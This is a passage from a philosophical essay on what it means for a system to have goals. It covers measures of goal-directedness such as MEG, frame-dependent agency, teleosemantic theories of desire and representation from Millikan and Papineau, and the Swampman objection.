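On another trip, the triangle set out for the magenta balloon and then turned toward the green one. The device explanation fits this path better if an agent must keep the same goal throughout, but the agent explanation fits much better if an agent may occasionally change its mind. The choice between them therefore depends partly on which kinds of agent the observer considers.

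Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how the observer measures complexity. A standard method assigns a weight of 2⁻ᴸ to a hypothesis that takes L bits to write down. Adding a program that works out the best action for a given goal turns any agent description into a device description. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the agent description can never be more than about 1,000 bits shorter than the device description, however complicated the behaviour. The agent description can gain a larger advantage if slow programs also count as complex, because the time spent planning then adds to the complexity of the device description but not to that of the agent description. Orseau and colleagues note that nearly everything may then start to look like an agent, and they suggest penalising agent descriptions to compensate. They write that the resulting probability is subjective and varies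 with the observer's background knowledge and biases.

### How well the cheese predicts the mouse

A later measure drops the rival hypothesis about devices and compares the goal with pure chance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To compute it we need a candidate utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success that a system could achieve by that function, we take the most random policy that achieves it. We then find which of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices. The score is the amount by which it beats a uniform guess. For one decision with n options, this is

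MEG = max E[log₂ q(action | situation) − log₂(1/n)],

where q is one of those most random policies and the average E is over what the system really does. Using the most random policy ensures that the prediction assumes nothing about the system except that it pursues the goal with a certain degree of competence.

In the simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor and sees cheese to its left or its right, each with probability one half. It goes one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The policies to consider are those on which the mouse goes toward the cheese with some fixed probability. If it really does so with probability p, the best predictor also uses p, and the score in bits is

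1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A mouse that always takes the cheese scores 1 bit. One that takes it 90 percent of the time scores 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or about 0.53. One that chooses at random scores 0, since knowing about the cheese doesn't help us to predict it. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn 1 bit into 0.69.)

The best predictor gives each action a weight of e^(βU), where U is the action's utility and β, the rationality parameter, stands for competence. For the 90-percent mouse, β is the natural logarithm of 3, so the weights are 3 and 1/3, and the first is 90 percent of their sum. Doubling the utilities would halve β and leave the prediction unchanged. This matters because utilities have no natural unit, and an earlier method made the same mouse look more goal-directed when its utilities doubled.

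MEG gives a score of zero for any goal that the system's choices cannot affect. The highest possible score rises with the number of decisions and options, so a mouse in a large maze can score higher than one in a corridor. MacDermott and colleagues say we should treat the score as evidence about a system's goals, because a low score may only mean that we measured the wrong variables.

Because MEG compares a goal's predictions with chance, it can attribute a goal even to the marble in the bowl. If the marble is equally likely to start to the left or the right of the lowest point, and we treat the direction in which it rolls as its decision, it scores 1 bit for the goal of reaching the bottom, just like the perfect mouse. Dennett would object that we can already explain everything about the marble from the physical stance. MEG doesn't reflect this objection, because it includes no test of whether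 a mechanical explanation would do as well.

MEG also can't be used to distinguish a system's final goal from a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. For example, a mouse that must reach the cheese to eat it scores at least as high for reaching it as for eating it. The researchers conclude that evidence of long-term goals should appear early, which could help anyone monitoring a machine.

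In one of their experiments, the goal that best predicted the behaviour diverged from the goal that produced it. They computed the best policies for a windy grid beside a cliff, where the rewarded region covered between one and four squares along each of two edges. As the region grew, the policy's score for its own reward function fell, because doing well became easier. The maximum score over all candidate utility functions stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than its own reward function did. We can't tell from this behaviour alone whether the system works out a route to the whole region or has only acquired a habit of going to one part of it. The two kinds of system would behave differently if the nearest squares were walled off.

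### A reading for every system

The simplest alternative to any proposed goal is indifference. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall a standard result from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a system's goals from its behaviour. If a reward function gives zero to everything, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. This is harmless by itself, because assuming a system is indifferent doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, and the zero function always has a MEG of 0. The goal of doing exactly what one does is the opposite extreme, because it predicts behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues grant that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, and therefore advise against measuring a language model's goals with respect to the text it produces.

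*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows how general the problem is. It imagines a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs and wants to describe it as if it had beliefs and a goal. To do this, the theorist uses a teleo-environment, an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions and sends back sensor readings. At each step it also signals success or no success, but the system never sees this signal. The description is permissible if no other policy would be more likely to achieve success at least once in that environment. The imaginary environment represents what the system believes, the success signal represents what it wants, and neither has to resemble anything in the system's real surroundings.

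McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible description, though it may be a trivial one in which the system can't succeed whatever it does. They then set a stricter standard, which requires the system's policy to be the only optimal one for the description. All deterministic systems meet this standard, and no others do. Random systems fail because other policies do equally well. If a policy that sometimes tosses a coin between left and right is optimal, then always going left at that point is also optimal, and so is always going right. For any deterministic system, whether a clock or a mouse, the theorist can imagine an environment in which a single departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible, so its policy is the only optimal one.

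Memory limits complicate the second result. Suppose a driver wants to leave the motorway at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both. Without that memory, his only optimal policy is a random one. He exits with probability one half at each exit, which gives him a 25 percent chance of success.

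Their work also shows how beliefs and goals can trade off against each other. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. On its first step it has a 90 percent chance of success, which would take it to situation X. Otherwise it goes to situation Y, which its sensors cannot distinguish from X. Action A would bring a second success in X, but only action B brings success in Y. The best policy is to do B, because a system in X has already succeeded. The system therefore acts as if it were certainly in Y, although an observer with the same sensor readings would say that it is probably in X.

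McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding rule value-laden filtering. The theorist updates the system's attributed beliefs on its sensor readings and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, even if it has. If the description was permissible before the update, the updated description always will be too. Ordinary updating works if the theorist instead chooses a description on which success can occur only once. The system behaves identically on both descriptions, but on the first it is sure that it is in Y and wants a success, while on the second it thinks that it has probably succeeded already and acts for the sake of the case in which it has not.

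These theorems rule out a test for goals that looks only for behaviour that some goal would make optimal, because every system would pass. They don't show that all descriptions are equally good. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would ever be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does, but they admit that their framework gives no reason to prefer another description.

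### Frames, black holes and missing cheese

Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that whether a system is an agent, like whether it has a goal, depends on an observer's choices. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame. A person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the environment. Whether something is the source of its action depends on which causal variables we include. Even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C. A fixed rule that links situations to actions looks adaptive if we count any change of output as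 adapting, but not if we notice that it always responds to the same situation in the same way.

The comparison with physics is less damaging than it sounds, because a train's speed depends on a frame of reference but is not up to us once we choose the frame. Physicists have exact rules for converting measurements from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues have no such rules, and they leave the formal definition of a frame to future work. They also claim that every choice is arbitrary, but they show only that in many cases at least two choices are plausible. Some choices seem clear, since few people would hesitate over where an owl ends and the air around it begins.

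Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the mouse example. Without the cheese, every path the mouse might follow is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching hard looks the same as one wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, random behaviour is also as good as any other, whether or not the mouse wants to be swallowed.

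When the cheese is missing, the mouse's score would be 0, as Rajcic and Søgaard concede in a footnote, although they first present the case as proof that the measure is too permissive. The measure is instead too strict, because even a hungry mouse that is searching every corner scores 0. Nagel's theory had a similar problem with the cat at the empty mousehole. MacDermott and colleagues can fairly reply that a score of 0 means only that there is no evidence of a goal, but they must then accept that the mouse may have a goal which its actual behaviour doesn't reveal. Dennett's theory can allow for this if the best interpretation must also predict what the mouse would do in other circumstances, such as when somebody puts the cheese back.

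That doesn't help with what Rajcic and Søgaard call granularity, the question of how finely to specify a goal. The mouse's behaviour may fit a desire for this piece of cheese, for any cheese or for the protein alone, just as Nora's fitted several desires for tea.

A second mouse makes the calculations harder. If it sees the first mouse walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the rival may be reasoning about it in turn. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become unmanageable. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system but doesn't reveal any objective property of the system.

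### Narrowing the choice

Preferring simple descriptions rules out the silliest goals, such as doing exactly what one does. That goal takes as long to write down as the behaviour itself, so by Dennett's standard it isn't a real pattern. But the length of a description depends on the language we write it in. Switching between any two general-purpose programming languages changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters when one account is vastly shorter than the other, but it may decide which is shorter when they are close. More evidence will settle a dispute between accounts that make different predictions, but if their predictions are the same, any advantage one has from the observer's choice of language will remain.

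Some of those rivals are equally short. Abel and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and the mouse in the corridor illustrates the difficulty. A mouse that wants cheese and always chooses the best action for getting it behaves exactly like a mouse that hates cheese and always chooses the worst action for avoiding it. MEG gives both hypotheses 1 bit. Dennett excludes the second because the intentional stance assumes rationality from the start and gives up that assumption only under pressure. That seems right for the mouse, since we would hardly call it hatred if it always led the mouse to cheese. The assumption is less obviously right for a man who keeps smoking after promising to stop. He may want to smoke and be insincere, or want to stop and be weak-willed, and it matters to him which of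 these we believe.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments could separate true goals from spurious ones. If the cheese has always been next to a lamp, we can move the lamp and see which one the mouse follows. How the mouse would respond is a fact about it that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. This makes experiments the best of the behavioural replies, but McGregor and colleagues' theorist already knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs and still has many permissible descriptions to choose from. To narrow the choice, we also need to favour simpler descriptions. *Discovering agents* proposes a causal test for agents that uses interventions more systematically, though the result depends on whether we include the process that created the system.

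Two chess programs might make identical moves although one compares possible futures and the other looks up stored replies. On Dennett's theory, they have the same desires. He rejects the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if the pattern seen in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett's reason is that many small causes could together produce orderly behaviour without any of them being the belief. That is possible, but we still need to explain why a prediction succeeds, especially if we want to rely on it in new conditions. The program that compares futures can probably cope with a position nobody anticipated, but the other will have no stored reply for it. An engineer who wants to know which program she has must look inside it as well as at its past games.

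Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such an examination can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained classifiers to identify from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that goals have no characteristic form inside a network, since different arrangements of weights can do the same job. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The networks sorted points and had no outcomes to pursue, and a classifier trained on raw weights may be the wrong tool for finding out what the weights compute. Even if two systems pursue cheese by different mechanisms, there can still be a fact about how each of them does it.

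Another of their examples is harder to answer. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. An investigator who opened its brain would find a detector for yellow, and an experimenter who put out a yellow sponge would see the mouse run to it. Both would conclude that the mouse is after yellow things, and they would predict its movements better than someone who thought it wanted cheese. Yet the mouse seems to make a mistake when it bites into the sponge. If it does, something other than the detector and the behaviour must make this a mistake, perhaps the way the mouse acquired the detector.

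## Goals as functions fixed by selection

The mouse that is aware only of yellow runs to a yellow sponge as readily as to cheese. If biting the sponge is a mistake, the reason may be that the mouse still runs to yellow things only because earlier runs ended in cheese. Many philosophers think that such facts about why a part or habit persists explain how a state can be about something and what a creature is trying to achieve.

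### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept those ancestors alive long enough to have offspring. The noise came with the pumping and made no difference to their survival. A trait's selected function is the effect for which selection kept it. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) describes the function of a type of thing as "what it has been doing to account for its continued reproduction".

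A thing can have a selected function that it fails to perform. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because the pumping of earlier hearts explains why it is there. On a rival theory, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual objection to this theory. A damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin contributes nothing, so it seems to have no function to fail at. Some defenders of the theory answer that a malfunction is a statistically unusual performance, but failure can be the usual result. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, and the blink reflex mostly shuts the eye when there is nothing to protect it from.

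Past selection fixes a system's selected function, so this function need not be the outcome that the system reaches most reliably or the one that best predicts its behaviour. It also doesn't depend on an interpreter, since hearts were for pumping before anybody knew that they pumped. In this sense, saying that a heart "should" pump is a claim about its history, not about what anyone ought to do.

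The selection need not take millions of years. Many philosophers count only recent selection, since penguins' flippers are not for flying even though their ancestors' wings were. Many also count learning by trial and error, which keeps a habit because of its results. The training of an artificial network may be a further case.

*Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) argues that natural selection is the wrong foundation for a theory of intentionality, because selection is a statistical pattern in a population, while the causes of evolution lie in the lives of individual organisms. This objection may not be very strong. Particular hearts kept particular animals alive by pumping, and those animals passed hearts on to their young. The definition of a selected function seems to require only these facts about individuals.

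### A frog and its tongue

Theories that explain content through functions are called teleosemantic, and their standard example is a frog. When something small and dark moves past, cells in the frog's visual system fire and the frog snaps its tongue at that spot. The visual system is the producer of the signal, and the mechanism that turns the head and shoots out the tongue is its consumer.

Papineau (2016) gives a general recipe for finding what such a signal represents. Suppose a consumer whose function is to achieve an end E responds to a signal R with behaviour B. Then R represents the condition that ensures B achieves E. In the frog, R is the firing of cells tuned to one spot, B is a snap at that spot, and E is the capture of an insect. The snap will capture an insect only if there is one at that spot, so R represents that an insect is there. If the cells fire when a speck of dirt drifts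 past, the frog has misrepresented the dirt as an insect.

The recipe does not depend on what usually causes the signal. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and respond by running into trees, looking up or looking down. If clouds and aeroplanes set off ninety-nine of every hundred "eagle" calls, the call would still mean that there is an eagle, because looking up helps the monkeys only when there is one. Selection can favour a signal that is usually false, because missing an eagle can be fatal and looking up needlessly does little harm. The simple causal theory, which gave Joan's thought the content "a cat or a small fox", would have to include clouds and aeroplanes in the meaning of the call.

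The recipe also offers an explanation of original intentionality. If a state had content only because someone interpreted it, the interpreter's thoughts would need an interpreter too, and so on without end. In Papineau's account, the consumer interprets the signal by acting on it, so no further thought is needed.

One objection is that false beliefs can be useful. For example, a thirsty monkey might set off for a stream that has dried up and find a pool on the way. Papineau answers that the monkey's thirst has fulfilled its function but the belief has not, since the belief's function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. A harder case is the belief, common among people who are not depressed, that they are more popular than they are. If this belief evolved because it makes them enterprising, it is useful precisely because it is false. Papineau replies that the belief has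 two functions, as an earlobe may help with both hearing and cooling, and that only the function of guiding action fixes its content. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money still needs the belief to be true.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

Jerry Fodor argued that selection does not determine what the frog's signal is about. If all the small, dark, moving things around the frog's ancestors were flies, and all the flies were small, dark and moving, then any frog that snapped at flies also snapped at small, dark, moving things. The frog's history seems to give no reason to say that the signal is about flies rather than small, dark, moving things. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that selection is a causal process, and that the darkness of the prey never helped a frog live longer.

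This reply doesn't settle the matter, because catching a fly had a chain of effects. The fly filled the frog's stomach, its nutrients entered the blood, and the frog lived to breed. Each of these effects helps explain why the mechanism spread, so a theory needs a principle for choosing among them.

Millikan starts from what the consumer of the signal needs. The frog's tongue mechanism spread because it supplied food, which it did when the signal coincided with food. The signal therefore means that there is frog food at that place. Critics object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that an infected fly, or a fly with a crow nearby, wouldn't have helped the frog either, so the content should be something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function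 of producing signals that match such conditions.

That answer appeals to the producer, which is the basis of Karen Neander's whole theory. She held that a perceptual state represents whatever the visual system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured frogs whose eyes responded to it. It favoured a response to small, dark, moving things, and this is what the signal represents. The visual system also responds to patterns of light on the retina, but it was selected to do that as a means of responding to the object. On this theory, a healthy frog that snaps at dirt has not misperceived anything. A frog with a damaged thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, does misperceive, and may attack an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

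Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state indicates something only if, in the right background conditions, the state never occurs without that thing. His example was a marine bacterium whose internal magnets guide it down into mud that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lure it upward to its death. This is an error if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free mud, but not if their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Adding a second sensor, for light, would not settle which function they have, because the inner state might then indicate "magnetic north or dim light".

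Dretske's 1986 solution was to require learning. If a creature can keep learning new signs of the same thing, its inner state cannot have the function of indicating any fixed list of signs. A mouse might learn to find cheese by its smell, then by its colour, then by the sound of a wrapper. Learning has recruited one inner state to indicate cheese through whichever sign is available. However, this solution denies determinate content to innate perceptual states. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, though he still thought it necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

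In *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, Jacob reports Millikan's objection to Dretske's whole approach. She argues that carrying information can't be a sign's function, because whether a sign carries information depends on what caused it, while a selected function is one of a thing's effects. Dretske's defenders could reply that the function belongs to the mechanism that produces the sign, since signs that carry information are among that mechanism's effects.

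Paul Pietroski invented a species to show how far such theories can diverge. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an enjoyable inner state caused by red things. These kimu climb a hill each dawn to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory the state means that there are no snorf here, and on Neander's it means that something is red. Pietroski thinks Millikan's answer is absurd, since the kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag.

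Papineau thinks people find it absurd to read the kimu's state as "no snorf here" because they imagine the kimu with ordinary colour vision. If the state served many ends, such as finding apples and avoiding blood, redness would be the condition relevant to all of them and the state would represent red. If it only sends the kimu uphill, "no snorf here" is a reasonable description. Dennett sees no harm in leaving it indeterminate what the state represents. Karl Bergman compares this indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and argues that there is good reason to think it doesn't spread to human beliefs and desires.

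The disagreement between Millikan and Neander matters less for goals than for perception, because Neander's theory covers what a creature perceives, not what it is trying to get. The mouse may be right that the sponge is yellow and still fail to get what it ran for. We need an account of directive states to say what it ran for.

### What a desire is for

Papineau's theory of desire and belief begins with desire. Its main steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through his earlier books, are these:

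1. Evolution or learning has kept our ability to form a certain type of desire because desires of that type brought about a certain result.
2. That result is what the desire is for, and the desire is satisfied when the result comes about.
3. Beliefs have the function of guiding action so that it satisfies whichever desires are active.
4. When someone acts on a belief, there is some condition that ensures that the action will satisfy the desire.
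5. That condition is what the belief represents, and the belief is true if the condition holds.

Suppose a hungry man walks to the fridge. His desire has the function of getting him food. The walk will get him food if there is some in the fridge, so the belief behind the walk is that there is food there. If the fridge is empty, his belief is false and he stays hungry.

Papineau avoids circularity by first using a desire's history to fix its content, then using that content to fix the content of the belief. The theory that a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring about an outcome instead used belief to explain desire. Papineau's theory also implies that the woman who tends to stutter has no desire to stutter, since neither evolution nor learning kept anything in her because it made her stutter.

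The fourth step is the weakest. The man also relies on beliefs about where the kitchen is and whether he can walk that far. Papineau proposes to apply the theory to whole sets of beliefs, then find what one belief contributes by comparing the sets it belongs to. But even if all the man's beliefs are true, he will get nothing to eat if gravity fails or the air runs out of oxygen, and he may have no beliefs about gravity or oxygen. The step seems to need a further condition, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

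The second step raises a different worry. If a desire is for whatever result explains its survival, every desire might turn out to be a desire for children. Our ancestors' desire for water, for example, got water into their bodies, which kept them alive, which let them have children. Papineau replies that a part has a specific function of its own, besides those it shares with other parts. Once we have divided the larger system into parts, a part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. The heart also helps to circulate oxygen, but if the blood carries no oxygen because the lungs have failed, nothing is wrong with the heart. Similarly, a desire for water has fulfilled its specific function once the water is in the body, even if a diseased stomach then makes the water useless.

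The evolutionary explanation of why we have a desire does not describe our own reasoning about means and ends. A couple who use contraception can therefore fully satisfy a desire for sex, even though that desire exists because it led to children. A creature can also want water as a final goal, even though evolution favoured that desire because of its further effects.

But if the most immediate effect is what counts, the desire for water would seem to be a desire to move one's arm, since the movement comes before the water. One answer is that a thirsty person lifts a glass on one occasion and kneels by a stream on another, and getting water is the first result that all the occasions share. Producing the particular movements is the function of the muscles and the nerves that control them. This is a good answer, but it relies on the flexibility of the behaviour as well as on its history.

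The frog has no such flexibility, and apparently no desires. Separate pathways in its brain control snapping, steering round obstacles and jumping away from looming shapes, and damage can disable one without affecting the others. In 2003 Papineau concluded that the content of the frog's signal was indeterminate. He has since changed his mind, because the prey-catching system has a specific function too. If the frog catches an insect but can't swallow it, that system has not malfunctioned. Its function is to catch flying insects, so the signal represents a flying insect.

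### States that describe and direct at once

Millikan defines a directive state as one whose function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they make its content true, as a blueprint guides a builder. A descriptive state is one whose content must already be true for the mechanisms that use it to succeed in the normal way. Some states meet both definitions, and she calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

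A hen that finds food calls her chicks, and they come and eat. The call's function is to bring them, so it directs them to come. Coming benefits them only if there is food where she is, so the call also describes food as being there. The chicks needn't infer that they should go from a belief about where the food is and a desire to eat. An animal can use separate beliefs and desires only if it can combine them to work out what to do, so Millikan infers that states that both describe and direct are more primitive. She suspects that human intentions also do both, because someone who intends to leave on Tuesday directs herself to leave and makes her other plans on the assumption that she will be gone.

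Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that these definitions make every representation a pushmi-pullyu. On this argument, even a plain belief must have some range of behaviour that it ought to prompt, so it would direct its owner to do something within that range. Millikan rejects the argument as a misreading of her theory.

Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics explains what a state represents by how the state contributes to a system's success. Success means producing outcomes that meet two conditions. The system produces them in response to varied inputs and in varied conditions, and natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised them. The theory doesn't require a sharp division between the parts that produce representations and the parts that use them, so it can apply to brains in which many parts interact. The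 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the background theory.

On Shea's account, a state directs the system to produce a condition if producing it helps explain how the system achieves the outcomes that selection has fixed as its functions. A state describes a condition if the explanation depends on the condition holding, but not on the state having brought it about. If a rat has one state that leads it to get sugar and another that correlates with where the sugar is, the first directs and the second describes. The first would be useless if the rat already had the sugar, and the second would be useless if the sugar were not there. An ordinary belief can lead to many different actions, and the fact that it produces one or another of them does not explain success, so the belief has no such directive content.

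A state can still play both roles. When the brain sends the command to hold out the right arm, muscles in the legs and pelvis tense to keep the body balanced, before the brain gets any sensory feedback that the arm has moved. The command directs the arm to rise. It also describes the arm as about to rise, because the adjustments keep a person upright only if the arm does rise.

None of this explains why a heart has no goal. Its contractions have the selected function of sending oxygen round the body, but it would be odd to say that they instruct the blood to deliver it. Ward (2026) proposes in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that a directive state represents an outcome only if it could bring that outcome about through different behaviours. A state in the part of a monkey's cortex that prepares movements counts as representing a grasp, because it can produce one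 with different fingers and from different starting positions. A nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes one muscle contract is only a trigger, and so is the heart. A bee's dance passes the test, because the bees that follow it adjust their flight to the wind.

The test depends on how finely we divide up behaviour. If beating at eighty and at ninety times a minute are different behaviours, the heart also passes. Ward suggests that the purposes of the explanation may determine which differences count, but then whether a state is a representation would vary with those purposes. Alternatively, two behaviours might count as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently.

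Ward's theory concerns what a state can cause, not what it was selected for, but Ward points out that it could have a teleosemantic version, in which the state must have the function of bringing about an outcome that different behaviours can achieve. This version would explain why a heart can have a function without having a goal. It would also narrow a theory like Millikan's, which arguably implies that every living thing, including bacteria and plants, has representations.

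### Desires that nobody has had before

John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Evolution can't have favoured this desire, and he has never been rewarded for acting on it, so the first of Papineau's steps seems to leave it without any content. The desire to kill oneself is as difficult for this step to explain, since it could hardly have spread by being satisfied. The desire for a sunny day is difficult too, because having it does nothing to bring one about.

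The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply that Papineau could make, because he says something similar about beliefs. On this view, selection gives content to some basic desires and beliefs, and the concepts in them get their content from the role they play there. People can then recombine those concepts into new desires and beliefs, as they recombine familiar words into new sentences. The reply is promising, but it needs an account of how a concept gets its own content from a few desires for things like food and warmth.

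Millikan instead derives a desire's function from the mechanisms that produce and use desires. A chameleon may turn a shade that no chameleon has ever been, and the shade still has the function of hiding the animal, because it comes from a mechanism whose function is to match the skin to the surroundings. Similarly, a unique desire to climb Mount Everest backward can get a function from the mechanisms that produce and use it. Their first function is to produce desires whose fulfilment would benefit the person, and their second is to help fulfil those desires. A suicidal desire can thus result from a failure of the first function and still be a desire for death, because the second function would be to help bring about that death.

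A desire may have a function even if it can't bring about its own fulfilment. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* explains that a mechanism working in abnormal conditions may produce something that can't perform the function it derives from that mechanism. A desire for rain tomorrow, or to square the circle, may have a function of this kind.

The comparison with the chameleon doesn't explain what connects each desire to its own outcome. All the chameleon's colours serve concealment, and it is easy to say what makes a colour right for a leaf, but John's desire and the climber's have different ends. The obvious candidate for the connection is the way each desire is built from concepts of phones, trees and mountains, in which case Millikan's reply needs the same account of concepts as Papineau's. Both replies also trace the new desire to parts with a history of selection, so they imply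 that an exact copy of John who came together by chance would not want to bury anything.

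## Whether having a goal depends on a system's history

A chance copy of John would dig the same hole under the magnolia tree and look just as satisfied once the phone was out of sight. If selection theories are right, the copy still wouldn't want to bury the phone, or want anything else, because it has no past. Many people find that hard to believe, and this is the standard objection to explaining goals by selection.

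### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp as lightning strikes a dead tree. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. As an objection to selection theories of desire, the case runs as follows:

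1. Swampman has the physical structure that Davidson had a moment earlier, and would behave as Davidson would have behaved.
2. Any creature with that structure and behaviour wants things.
3. According to selection theories, a creature wants something only if natural selection or learning kept some of its states, or the mechanisms that produce them, because of their effects.
4. Neither natural selection nor learning has yet acted on anything in Swampman.

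If 1 and 2 are true, Swampman wants things. If 3 and 4 are true, selection theories imply that he does not. So if all four are true, selection theories are false.

Davidson himself rejected premise 2. He thought that Swampman, having no personal past, could not recognise Davidson's friends, whom it had never met, and had no thoughts at all. That seems right about the friends, but it is less obvious that a creature must have encountered anything before it can want a drink.

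Millikan also rejects premise 2, mainly because Swampman has no evolutionary past. In 1984 she denied that a double formed by accident could believe, intend, fear or hope for anything. In *On Swampkinds* she defends this by arguing about what makes a group of things a proper subject for science. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, because frogs copy their genes from other frogs and selection weeds out most harmful changes. Human beings resemble one another for the same kind of reason, but Swampman resembles Davidson because their molecules have the same arrangement. Since humans salivate at food and Swampman is a copy of one, we can infer that he probably does too. But no causal process connects his reflex with ours, so Millikan concludes that human psychology is not about him.

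This shows that Swampman isn't human, but not that he lacks goals, since an owl isn't human either and still wants voles. Her other argument is more directly about goals. Since nothing in Swampman is there for a reason, none of his organs can work properly or improperly. If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, she writes, then making soup is as much its function as thinking. If he reached for a glass and closed his hand on air, nothing would make that a mistake. The argument succeeds only if history is the only source of such standards, which is false according to several of the theories discussed below.

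### Why a miracle might not matter

David Papineau used to answer that a powerful theory may overrule our intuitions about strange cases. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, he describes how a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, talked him out of this by asking whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first thought he could say that Swamppeople might be conscious even if they had no beliefs or desires. The student pointed out that cows and pigs are presumably conscious too, and most people think it acceptable to kill them painlessly. Killing a person is worse because people have plans and relationships, which Swamppeople lack according to the theory.

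Papineau now accepts that it would be wrong to eat them, and argues that this is no objection to teleosemantics. We ordinarily identify desires by their role, which includes what they lead people to do. Teleosemantics, on his reading, is the claim that selected states fill this role in the actual world. He compares it with the discovery that water is H2O. A traveller dying of thirst in an imaginary world would gladly drink a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical composition, and chemists would still be right that water is H2O. Because we care about the role and not about what fills it, Papineau does not object to a patient being happy with a brain implant that restores her beliefs, even if the implant formed by chance in the laboratory overnight.

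So Papineau can accept premise 2 and reject premise 3 as a claim about every possible creature. But the comparison with water has a weakness. Being H2O helps explain why water is clear and flows, but Davidson's ancestry doesn't seem to explain in the same way how his thirst works now, because Swampman's thirst works identically without that ancestry. A defender could reply that ancestry instead explains why so many different animals have such similar arrangements for fitting their behavior to their circumstances.

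*Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters 2014) argues that the Swampman objection can't be dismissed on the grounds that Swampman is fictitious, and restates it without a fictitious creature. Papineau agrees that real cases would be a threat. He says that a few exceptions might not matter, but that if there were plenty of real Swamppeople, selected states would not be what fills the role of desire.

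This reply is a substantial concession. It makes selection a fact about the desires we already know of, and leaves open whether something new could fill the same role without a history of selection. Machines are a more pressing case than Swampman because they exist, but few of them lack a relevant past. Papineau notes that a designed implant would have a selection history of a sort, through the beliefs and desires of the technician who made it.

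### Two meanings of "optimised"

Abram Demski's version of teleosemantics relies less on biology. His essay *Teleosemantics!* holds that a symbol means what it "has been optimized to accurately reflect". On this view, a map of Lyon is about Lyon and not the reverse because the mapmaker changes the map to fit the streets, even though each carries as much information about the other. We can extend the idea to directive states, since a builder does the opposite and changes the house to fit the plan.

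The theory also allows for large-scale error. A blindfolded woman in Paris who believes she is in London may have a detailed but entirely wrong picture of her surroundings. On Demski's theory it is still a picture of her surroundings, because an attempt to make something accurate can fail completely. If a map were about whatever it fits best, it would be hard to say what her picture was about. Lies are harder for the theory to explain, because someone who says that the sun is green today has not chosen those words to match the sun. Demski replies that the words keep their meaning because a whole community works to keep its language accurate, by discouraging lies and correcting people who say "wire" when they mean a hose.

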